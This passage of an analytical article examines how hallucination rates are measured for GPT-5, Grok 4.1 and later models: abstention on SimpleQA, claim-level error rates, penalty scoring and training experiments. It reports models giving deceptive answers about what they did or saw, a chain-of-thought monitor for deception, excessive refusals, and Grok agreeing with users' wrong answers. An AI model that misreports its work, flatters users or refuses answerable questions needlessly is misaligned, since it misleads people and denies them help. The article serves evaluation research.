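Even so, comparing two different models cannot prove what caused the drop, because the totals don't show how gpt-5-thinking-mini would have done on the questions it skipped. If it would have got a quarter of them right, it could have answered 35% of all questions correctly, far more than o4-mini, but skipped many of those. But if nearly all its answers to the skipped questions would have been wrong, it could answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini and was much better at skipping the ones it couldn't.

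The tests by Zhao and colleagues favor the second explanation. They used the developer version, GPT-5 mini, which let them vary how long the same model reasoned. When its average reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), its error rate on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 points, mostly because it attempted questions that it had previously skipped. Its share of right answers showed no consistent increase. If GPT-5 mini had been able to answer many of the skipped questions correctly, that share should have risen when it attempted more of them. Sampling 15 answers to each question and taking the most common one also raised the share of right answers on SimpleQA by only about 1 point.

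Training a model to abstain can produce a very similar pattern with no change in its knowledge. When Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for expressing uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer, its accuracy on attempted answers to PopQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, close to the change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini. The share of all questions answered correctly fell slightly. A second term in the training discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behavior. The easiest way to score well on both terms was to keep its confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with an admission of uncertainty. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained gpt-5-thinking-mini this way, but the experiment shows that such training would be enough to produce a similar pattern.

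The 52% figure also depends on how the test was run. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for only the answer, with practically no reasoning, it declined 2.6% of the questions and got 82.4% wrong. At low reasoning effort, it declined 37.3%, got 22.1% right and got 40.6% wrong. When they told it to answer only if it was sure, it declined more than 80%. They considered this so excessive that they dropped the instruction for this model. OpenAI's table doesn't specify the prompt or the reasoning effort. Depending on those settings, GPT-5 mini's error rate can be above o4-mini's 75% or below 20%.

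GPT-5 mini also declines many questions outside SimpleQA. *KGHaluBench* asks for a 200-word overview of a person, place or work that includes three particular facts, and GPT-5 mini declined 49.67% of those questions. *KGHaluBench* warns that a model that abstains too often is of limited use. GPT-5 mini is clearly safer than o4-mini for someone who would have believed the wrong answers, but someone who checks every answer gains less from it because it doesn't give more correct ones.

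### Training to admit failure

OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it could not do what a user had asked. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the web browser or made it return error codes. OpenAI also deleted necessary parts of users' requests, such as the image in a question about one. Earlier models had tended to make something up in these situations.

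OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on tests of the same kind, counting an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or seen. One test used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9% of the time. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, and on programming tasks with an obstacle they were 47% and 17%.

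These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training. A model could learn to check for a missing image without getting better at detecting when it can't recall a date. OpenAI also looked for deception in ordinary use, using a second model to monitor the chains of thought behind a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. When OpenAI tested the monitor on labeled examples, about one in five of its flags was a false alarm.

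The gain was smaller on a broader test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which gathers 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, some ask about things nobody knows, and some leave out necessary information. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The main score is recall, the share of such questions on which the model holds back, asks for clarification or points out the problem. OpenAI reports a recall of 0.44 for o3 and 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking, so gpt-5-thinking still gave a definite answer to nearly half of these questions.

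Recall doesn't account for needless abstentions, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 1. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. They found that precision was generally high, and they concentrated on recall, but they had tested older models such as GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI published the recall for gpt-5-thinking but no measure of its needless abstentions. The rise from 0.44 to 0.53 could reflect better judgment or a greater tendency to decline questions of every kind.

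The system card's results on BBQ, a test of social bias, may also bear on this. Some BBQ questions come with a text that gives the answer, and others come with a text that leaves it open. gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3 on the open questions but slightly worse when the text gave the answer. Choosing "unknown" too readily would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary mistakes.

This training doesn't explain the abstentions on SimpleQA well. OpenAI describes it for gpt-5-thinking, which declined to answer only 5% of SimpleQA questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two behaved so differently. SimpleQA also requires a different skill from the impossible tasks. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the model has to recognize when it doesn't know it, whereas in the impossible tasks the problem lies in the request or the tools.

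The improvement on missing images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, separates prompts with strict answer formats from those with lenient ones. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave deceptive answers 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI says the model put the required format ahead of abstaining. That explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose with lenient formats, from 34.1% to 54%. In the sample of ordinary conversations, deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. The December results may not be fully comparable with August's 9%, because OpenAI had not separated strict from lenient formats then.

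The December card drops the SimpleQA table and instead measures factual errors on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has neither a SimpleQA table nor a section on hallucinations among its basic safety tests. Neither card reports how many short answers were right and how many were wrong, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's newer models abstain as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini did.

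## GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 on long answers: errors per claim and per response

An ordinary chatbot answer can mix true and false factual statements, so a grader can't mark the whole answer right or wrong. Developers count the false statements instead. The claim-level error rate is the share of factual statements that are false, and the response-level error rate is the share of responses with at least one false statement. OpenAI used both measures for GPT-5 in August 2025, and xAI used the first for Grok 4.1 in November. Each company reported that its new model's claim-level error rate on real users' questions was about two thirds lower than an older model's.

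### Grading a long answer

The usual method comes from FActScore, a 2023 test. FActScore broke answers into "atomic facts" and checked them against Wikipedia, according to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). OpenAI adapted the method for GPT-5, using its o3 model with web search as the grader. The GPT-5 system card includes the grading prompts.

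First, o3 reads the question and the answer and lists the factual claims, each as a sentence that makes sense on its own. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama yields six claims, including that he is a politician, that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017. o3 is instructed to skip fiction, list a repeated claim only once and ignore claims unrelated to the question. A long answer can yield up to 100 claims.

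Separate runs of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten. The model can search the web up to three times per claim, and it marks each claim true, false or unsure. It is supposed to let a claim pass if it is false only because the first step garbled it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts claims marked unsure in the error rate.

Coverage on long answers depends on how many relevant facts the model states and how often it declines to answer at all. The claim-level error rate measures neither. Suppose someone asks for a biography of a minor composer, and the model makes 20 claims, 16 true and 4 false. Its confidence is low for six of them, such as dates and teachers' names, and three of those six are false.

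| Answer | True claims | False claims | Claim-level error rate | Contains an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 16 | 4 | 20% | Yes |
| Six doubtful details left out | 13 | 1 | 7% | Yes |
| Four safest facts only | 4 | 0 | 0% | No |
| Full answer plus 20 obvious facts | 36 | 4 | 10% | Yes |

Leaving out the six doubtful details lowers the error rate by nearly two thirds without adding to the model's knowledge. The reader loses three true facts and avoids three false ones, which may well be worthwhile. Padding the original answer with 20 obvious facts instead halves the error rate, but the reader still gets all four false statements.

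The response-level rate depends even more directly on length. If each claim has the same chance *w* of being wrong, and errors occur independently, an answer with *n* claims has this chance of containing at least one error:

1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. Padding an answer with more claims therefore can't lower the error rate per response, but leaving out doubtful claims can lower the rates per response and per claim. When both rates fall, counting the true claims helps show whether the model got better or just said less.

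### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's main test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A grading model with web access looked for minor and major errors. The claim-level rate includes both kinds, while the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error. The system card's text gives these rates as percentage reductions. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the average number of correct claims per response, so the number of wrong ones can be estimated (last column).

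| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |

The estimate assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses and that every claim was either correct or wrong.

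From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were wrong fell by 65%, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. gpt-5-thinking also made slightly fewer claims, about 7.5 per response compared with 8.8, but this explains little of the improvement. Wrong claims fell by 0.78 per response, of which 0.11 came from making fewer claims and 0.67 from a lower error rate per claim. If o3 had dropped claims at random to match gpt-5-thinking's total, it would have kept about 6.6 correct claims and 0.96 wrong ones per response, compared with gpt-5-thinking's 7.2 and 0.34.

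Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking made more correct claims per response (7.2 versus 6.8) and about a third as many wrong ones. Saying less can't explain both results. But the gain may not come from knowing more, because the models could search the web and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to browse more effectively.

gpt-5-main did less well. Its claim-level rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and 44% fewer of its responses had a major error. But it made 0.9 fewer correct claims per response and only 0.38 fewer wrong ones, so it gave up between two and three correct claims for each wrong one it avoided. Fewer claims account for almost 40% of the drop in wrong claims. Leaving out claims at random would have cost GPT-4o still more, since about seven of its claims were correct for each wrong one. gpt-5-main was therefore more accurate as well as briefer.

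The loss of correct claims matters less if they were filler, as some of GPT-4o's may have been. OpenAI didn't publish the length of the answers, the number of conversations or how often each model declined to answer. If gpt-5-main declined more often, those responses would have contained no claims and lowered its average number of claims per response, even if its other answers were as detailed as GPT-4o's.

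The grader's accuracy is also in doubt. OpenAI had people check claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdict on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with error rates of 4.5% to 12.9%. On an ordinary mix of claims, a grader that called everything true would have agreed with people more than 85% of the time. Either OpenAI chose unusually difficult claims for this check or the grader makes many mistakes, and the card doesn't describe the sample.

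Such mistakes affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between models. If the grader wrongly flags the same share of true claims in every model's answers, the real improvement is larger than the measured one. The comparison would be misleading if the grader were more lenient with GPT-5, for example because GPT-5 phrased its claims too vaguely for a search to refute them. OpenAI reports only one agreement figure, so outsiders can't check whether the grader was equally strict with each model.

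OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), rounds the response-level reductions to about 45% and 80% and describes the responses as less likely to contain "a factual error", omitting the word "major". gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim for every three responses. If those errors occurred independently, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in some responses, which would make the real share lower, but it is likely still well above the 4.8% with a major error.

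### LongFact and FActScore

OpenAI also tested the models on questions from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, using the two-step procedure with o3 as the grader. LongFact's questions, written by a language model, ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The table shows the claim-level error rates from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

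| Model | Concepts, no browsing | Objects, no browsing | Biographies, no browsing | Concepts, browsing | Objects, browsing | Biographies, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | – | – | – |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
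| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The charts identify the models through a legend, so the reader has to match each bar to a name. A table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives similar no-browsing figures for all the reasoning models, which confirms their matches. The table doesn't include gpt-5-main or GPT-4o, so their matches depend only on the order of the legend. Even if their rows were swapped, both models would have far lower error rates than o3.

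OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three tests, with and without browsing, and its charts support this. But o3 is a weak baseline without browsing, because GPT-4o's error rates were between a quarter and a seventh of o3's. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking made about a third fewer errors per claim in biographies and slightly more on both parts of LongFact. The developer table shows that GPT-4.1, another older model that does not reason before answering, also made far fewer errors than o3. Its error rates were 0.7%, 1.1% and 6.7%, against 5.2%, 6.8% and 23.5% for o3.

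People who had been using o3 did get a real improvement, but much of it came from correcting a weakness specific to OpenAI's previous reasoning models. gpt-5-main, which doesn't reason at length, did no better than GPT-4o on these tests, and its error rate in biographies was slightly higher.

Browsing cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% on biographies, but only from 5.9% to 4.5% on concepts. OpenAI's browsing chart omits GPT-4o, so it can't be used to compare o3 with GPT-4o. On the ChatGPT conversations, where both models could browse, they had almost the same error rate per claim, so choosing o3 as the baseline didn't inflate GPT-5's improvement on that test.

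OpenAI did not publish claim counts for LongFact or FActScore, and the small models' results suggest that these counts matter. gpt-5-thinking-mini had the same 3.7% error rate in FActScore's biographies as gpt-5-thinking, though it answered well under half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Its error rate was a tenth of o4-mini's, though o4-mini answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly. A model with about as much factual knowledge as o4-mini can hardly have a tenth of its error rate without leaving out uncertain facts or declining to write some of the biographies.

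GPT-5 mini's many refusals in *KGHaluBench*, which also asks for long answers, are further evidence of this. For models without web access, OpenAI also told its graders to ignore any statement that no reliable information about a topic is available online. A response that said only this would yield no claims, so it could not raise the error rate. OpenAI presumably added the instruction because some models gave such responses, but it doesn't report how many.

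The evidence is weaker for gpt-5-thinking. It abstained on only 5% of SimpleQA questions, but in a long answer a model can leave out a doubtful date without saying so. Its biographies may contain as many facts as o3's or far fewer. On the ChatGPT conversations, it made only slightly fewer correct claims than o3, so a large loss of detail is less likely.

### Accuracy, detail and relevance together

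In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) studied how training a model to make fewer errors affects the amount of detail in its answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to reason before answering factual questions. An automatic tool called VeriScore then extracted the claims from each answer and searched Google for supporting evidence. Precision is the share of claims for which it found support, so a claim that VeriScore can't confirm lowers precision even if it is true.

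Training for precision alone has an obvious loophole, since one safe fact scores as well as 50 correct ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw models learn to give much shorter answers. Rewarding detail as well opened a second loophole. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore scored each answer in three parts:

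reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

*T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that are supported, so the first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *W* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant facts. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions, including LongFact and the FActScore biographies. The last column is based on GPT-4o's comparisons of each trained model's answers with the original model's.

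| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also made many more supported claims than the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. It had padded them with true but irrelevant general statements. So a high count of correct claims doesn't guarantee a better answer either. OpenAI's instruction to list only relevant claims helps somewhat, but it allows any claim whose subject is related to something in the question, so facts about immigration law might be counted in an answer about an immigration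 attorney.

The model trained for precision and relevance is the best evidence that such gains can be real. It made 23% more supported claims than the original model and half as many unsupported ones, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. It had no search tool, so training alone can make long answers more accurate without making them less informative.

(Training on precision alone did not shorten the answers in this comparison. The formula may be part of the reason. Because of the extra 1 under the fraction, an answer with a single supported claim earns only 0.5, while one with 50 supported claims earns 0.98.)

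In an earlier stage of the same training, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had the model imitate its own most precise answers. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the new answers 51% of the time, so its preferences alone would not have revealed the lost detail.

They also compared two reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models. Both reasoning models were less precise, just as o3 was less precise than GPT-4o. Alibaba's QwQ-32B partly made up for this with more supported claims (27.3, against 21.9 for Qwen 2.5), but DeepSeek-R1 made fewer than DeepSeek-V3 (27.0 against 30.7). A high error rate can therefore come with more detail or less, and OpenAI's LongFact and FActScore percentages don't show which was true of o3.

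Nobody checked the study's grading by hand, because doing so costs about $4 per long response. Training and testing also used versions of VeriScore, so some of the gain may reflect what VeriScore accepts.

### Grok 4.1

xAI announced in *Grok 4.1* (2025) that training had reduced factual errors on information-seeking questions. On a sample of real user queries, the error rate per claim fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1, a drop of 65%. On 500 biography questions from FActScore, it fell from 9.89% to 2.97%, a drop of 70%. xAI tested both models in non-reasoning mode with web search.

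xAI computed these rates differently from a simple share of all claims. It worked out the percentage of wrong claims in each response and then averaged the percentages, so a short response counts as much as a long one. Suppose one response has 1 wrong claim out of 2 and another has 2 wrong out of 50. xAI's method gives an average of 27%, although only 3 of the 52 claims, or 6%, are wrong. OpenAI's 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and xAI's 4.22% for Grok 4.1 look alike, but they come from different questions and graders and possibly from different formulas.

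The method also doesn't specify how to score a response when a model declines to answer. Such a response contains no claims, so a tester can either drop it or count it as error-free. If xAI counted refusals as error-free, they would lower the average. But Grok 4 Fast would have had to refuse 70% of the biography questions at random to reach 2.97% through refusals alone. That seems very unlikely for a model with web search, so refusals probably don't explain the whole drop. Leaving out doubtful details could explain much more of it.

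xAI's announcement doesn't give the number of claims per answer, the length of the answers or the number of refusals. It doesn't identify the grader or report how often people agreed with it. It also omits the number of user queries in the sample and the number of searches each model ran. The searches matter because, as xAI itself notes, quick models with search tools can make factual errors when they have a limited budget for using them. If Grok 4.1 searched more often than Grok 4 Fast, it could have made fewer errors without any change in what it knew. Neither result measures how well Grok answers from memory, which AA-Omniscience tests.

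One pair of sample answers in the announcement shows how a change in style could affect the error rate. When asked for the best places to visit in San Francisco, the older Grok quoted seven prices, including $40 to $50 for Alcatraz tickets and $2.50 for a ride on public transport. Grok 4.1 quoted no prices, though it included other details that a grader could check, such as the eight hairpin turns of Lombard Street. Prices change often, so they are among the claims most likely to be wrong. xAI presumably picked this example to show the new model's style, and one pair of answers can't establish the average. Published claim counts would show whether Grok 4.1 usually leaves such details out.

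The choice of baseline is also narrow. xAI didn't publish the same rates for Grok 4, its larger reasoning model, or for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) compares the new model with Grok 4 but contains no factual error rates. It does report a test in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time, Grok 4.1 with reasoning 19%, and Grok 4.1 without reasoning 23%. A sample of ordinary queries would catch this kind of error only when users happened to suggest wrong answers.

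### OpenAI's later models

In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes the same two error rates and says GPT-5.2 Thinking is on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five areas, including finance, law and current events. The text doesn't give the number of claims.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* describes the improvement more favorably, reporting that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both descriptions can be accurate if errors were already rare. A fall from 5% to 3.5% of responses, for instance, would be a 30% reduction but a drop of only 1.5 percentage points.

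According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, but doesn't say how many. The share of correct claims could rise by 23% only if no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI may mean that the error rate per claim fell by 23%.

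On that reading, a rough calculation shows how much longer the answers must have become. An answer with 10 claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, has a 65% chance of containing an error. If the chance per claim falls to 7.7% and the length stays the same, the answer's chance of containing an error drops to 55%. For it to drop by only 3%, to 63%, the answer must grow to about 12.5 claims. It would then contain about one false claim, as before, and 11.5 true ones instead of 9. GPT-5.5's users would be getting more information with about the same number of errors, whereas leaving out doubtful details would give them less information.

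The test also favors new models, because OpenAI used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, notes that this should give any new model a small edge. Even a new model that was no better overall would make some of its mistakes on other questions, which the test leaves out.

OpenAI made a similar claim for GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT. Jay Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the company found 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, the reduction was 37.3%. If these figures compare the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that were false, shorter answers alone would produce some reduction.

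OpenAI does publish answer lengths for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. In March 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters, compared with 2,676 for GPT-5.2. HealthBench can reward longer answers because they have more chances to meet its criteria, so in the GPT-5.5 card OpenAI subtracts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 before this correction (64.2 to 63.1) but lower after it (50.9 to 57.7). The card describes no such correction for factual error rates, which a model can improve by leaving things out.

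## Scores that subtract points for wrong answers: OpenAI's proposal and its critics

In September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI proposed that the main tests of language models subtract points for wrong answers. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI made the proposal in a paper with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that models keep hallucinating partly because most tests score "I don't know" as a failure, so a guess can only help.

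Some hallucinations begin in pretraining, the first stage of training. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday that it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many similar facts the text omits. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the text it learned from, which pretraining encourages.

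A model can avoid these errors without learning the missing dates by saying that it doesn't know them. But a test that scores only accuracy gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses September 10 for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses this way scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

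Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, a multiple-choice test, and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Nine give no credit for saying "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, following instructions that suggest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Tests that penalize errors already exist, but Kalai and colleagues expect them to have little effect while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

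The paper doesn't test that last step, which is a claim about how companies behave. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was 2 points below o4-mini's, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always prevent a release.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Kalai and colleagues would add an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

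*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. Abstaining always scores zero, so answering improves the expected score only in that case.

With *t* = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, so the model should give it. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving at either threshold (+0.6 and +0.2). At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and at 0 there is no penalty, which is the same as ordinary accuracy scoring.

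(The September paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. The formula gives 3, which is also the figure in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

Some exams for people have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Many hallucination tests also penalize errors, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold because no single threshold suits every use. When the penalty is secret, a model that answers less often does better if the penalty is harsh, and one that answers more often does better if it is mild, regardless of either model's knowledge. Stating the threshold lets one model do best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers.

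They call this ability behavioral calibration, and testers can check it by running the same questions at several thresholds. Such a test would also provide information that totals of right, wrong and withheld answers leave out. At a threshold of 0, the model has to give its best guess every time, which shows how many answers it can get right. At higher thresholds, the results show which of those correct answers it withholds.

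### GPT-5 under different penalties

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for GPT-5 show how much the choice of penalty matters. gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The table gives scores in points per 100 questions for both models and the older o4-mini.

| Penalty | Matching threshold | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
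| 0 | 0% | 55 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | −4 | −51 |
| 2 | 67% | −25 | −30 | −126 |
| 3 | 75% | −65 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −305 | −212 | −651 |

At a penalty of 1, which the benchmark AA-Omniscience uses, the large model scores much higher than the small one. At a penalty of 3, it scores lower. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 2.4 (33/14), where the large model's 14 extra wrong answers cancel out its 33 extra right ones. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the true value could be anywhere from 2.1 to 2.6. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.04, so almost anyone who minds wrong answers at all should prefer it.

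At the penalty where the two GPT-5 models swap ranks, both score well below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them. gpt-5-thinking drops below zero at a penalty of about 1.4, and gpt-5-thinking-mini at about 0.85. The smaller model gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though it abstained often.

These scores apply penalties after the fact. SimpleQA doesn't tell models that wrong answers lose points, so the table doesn't show how either model would do if told about the penalty. In Zhao and colleagues' test, which instructed GPT-5 to answer only when sure, the model would have scored about +27 at a penalty of 1 and −3 at a penalty of 3, compared with +15 and −65 in OpenAI's results. The two tests differed in other ways, and the instruction didn't specify a confidence threshold. Still, under a penalty of 3, adding one sentence to the prompt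 may raise the score more than choosing between the large model and the small one.

Less knowledge can make it easier for a model to decide when to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can respond "I don't know," while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly.

### Costs to users

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in Live Science that OpenAI's remedy would reduce hallucinations but spoil the experience of using a chatbot. Chatbots would decline a smaller share of everyday questions than the 52% that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined on SimpleQA, but they would still decline some that they now answer.

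People who can check what they are told lose the most when a model withholds answers. At a threshold of 75%, a model should withhold an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. That makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. A programmer who can test a suggested command by running it would rather have the answer. Someone asking about a drug dose might want a threshold above 90%.

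Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the problem, the product and the user. They propose stating a confidence threshold anyway, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A company could then set a low threshold for casual chat and a high one for medical advice, so a test with penalties wouldn't force a product to refuse often. This works only if models follow the threshold they are given. A model that learned general caution from a harsh penalty would also be cautious in casual chat.

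Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" misses other options, such as hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. This sorting also treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous medical error alike. Several of the ten benchmarks rely on language models as graders, which sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct, and a penalty can't discourage errors that the grader misses.

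### Training the same model with and without a penalty

Researchers can also use a penalty for wrong answers as a training signal in reinforcement learning. They can train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the scoring. Any difference between the copies then has fewer possible explanations than a difference between two released models.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with different scoring rules. One copy earned points only for right answers. Another earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets, with and without documents that might contain the answer. *KARL* reports a similar experiment with the same model on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real search users. The withheld shares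 for *TruthRL* are 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, average of four sets, no documents | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | Penalty of 1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| TruthRL, CRAG with documents | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | Accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
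| | Penalty of 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| KARL, Natural Questions, no documents | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Accuracy only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL's own method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

When the model answered without documents, training with a penalty for wrong answers cut wrong answers by 32.6 percentage points and right ones by only 1.1. If the untrained model had skipped as many questions at random, it would have got about 19% right and 32% wrong. The trained model got about 12 points more right and 12 points fewer wrong than that, so it had learned which questions to skip. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the model trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong.

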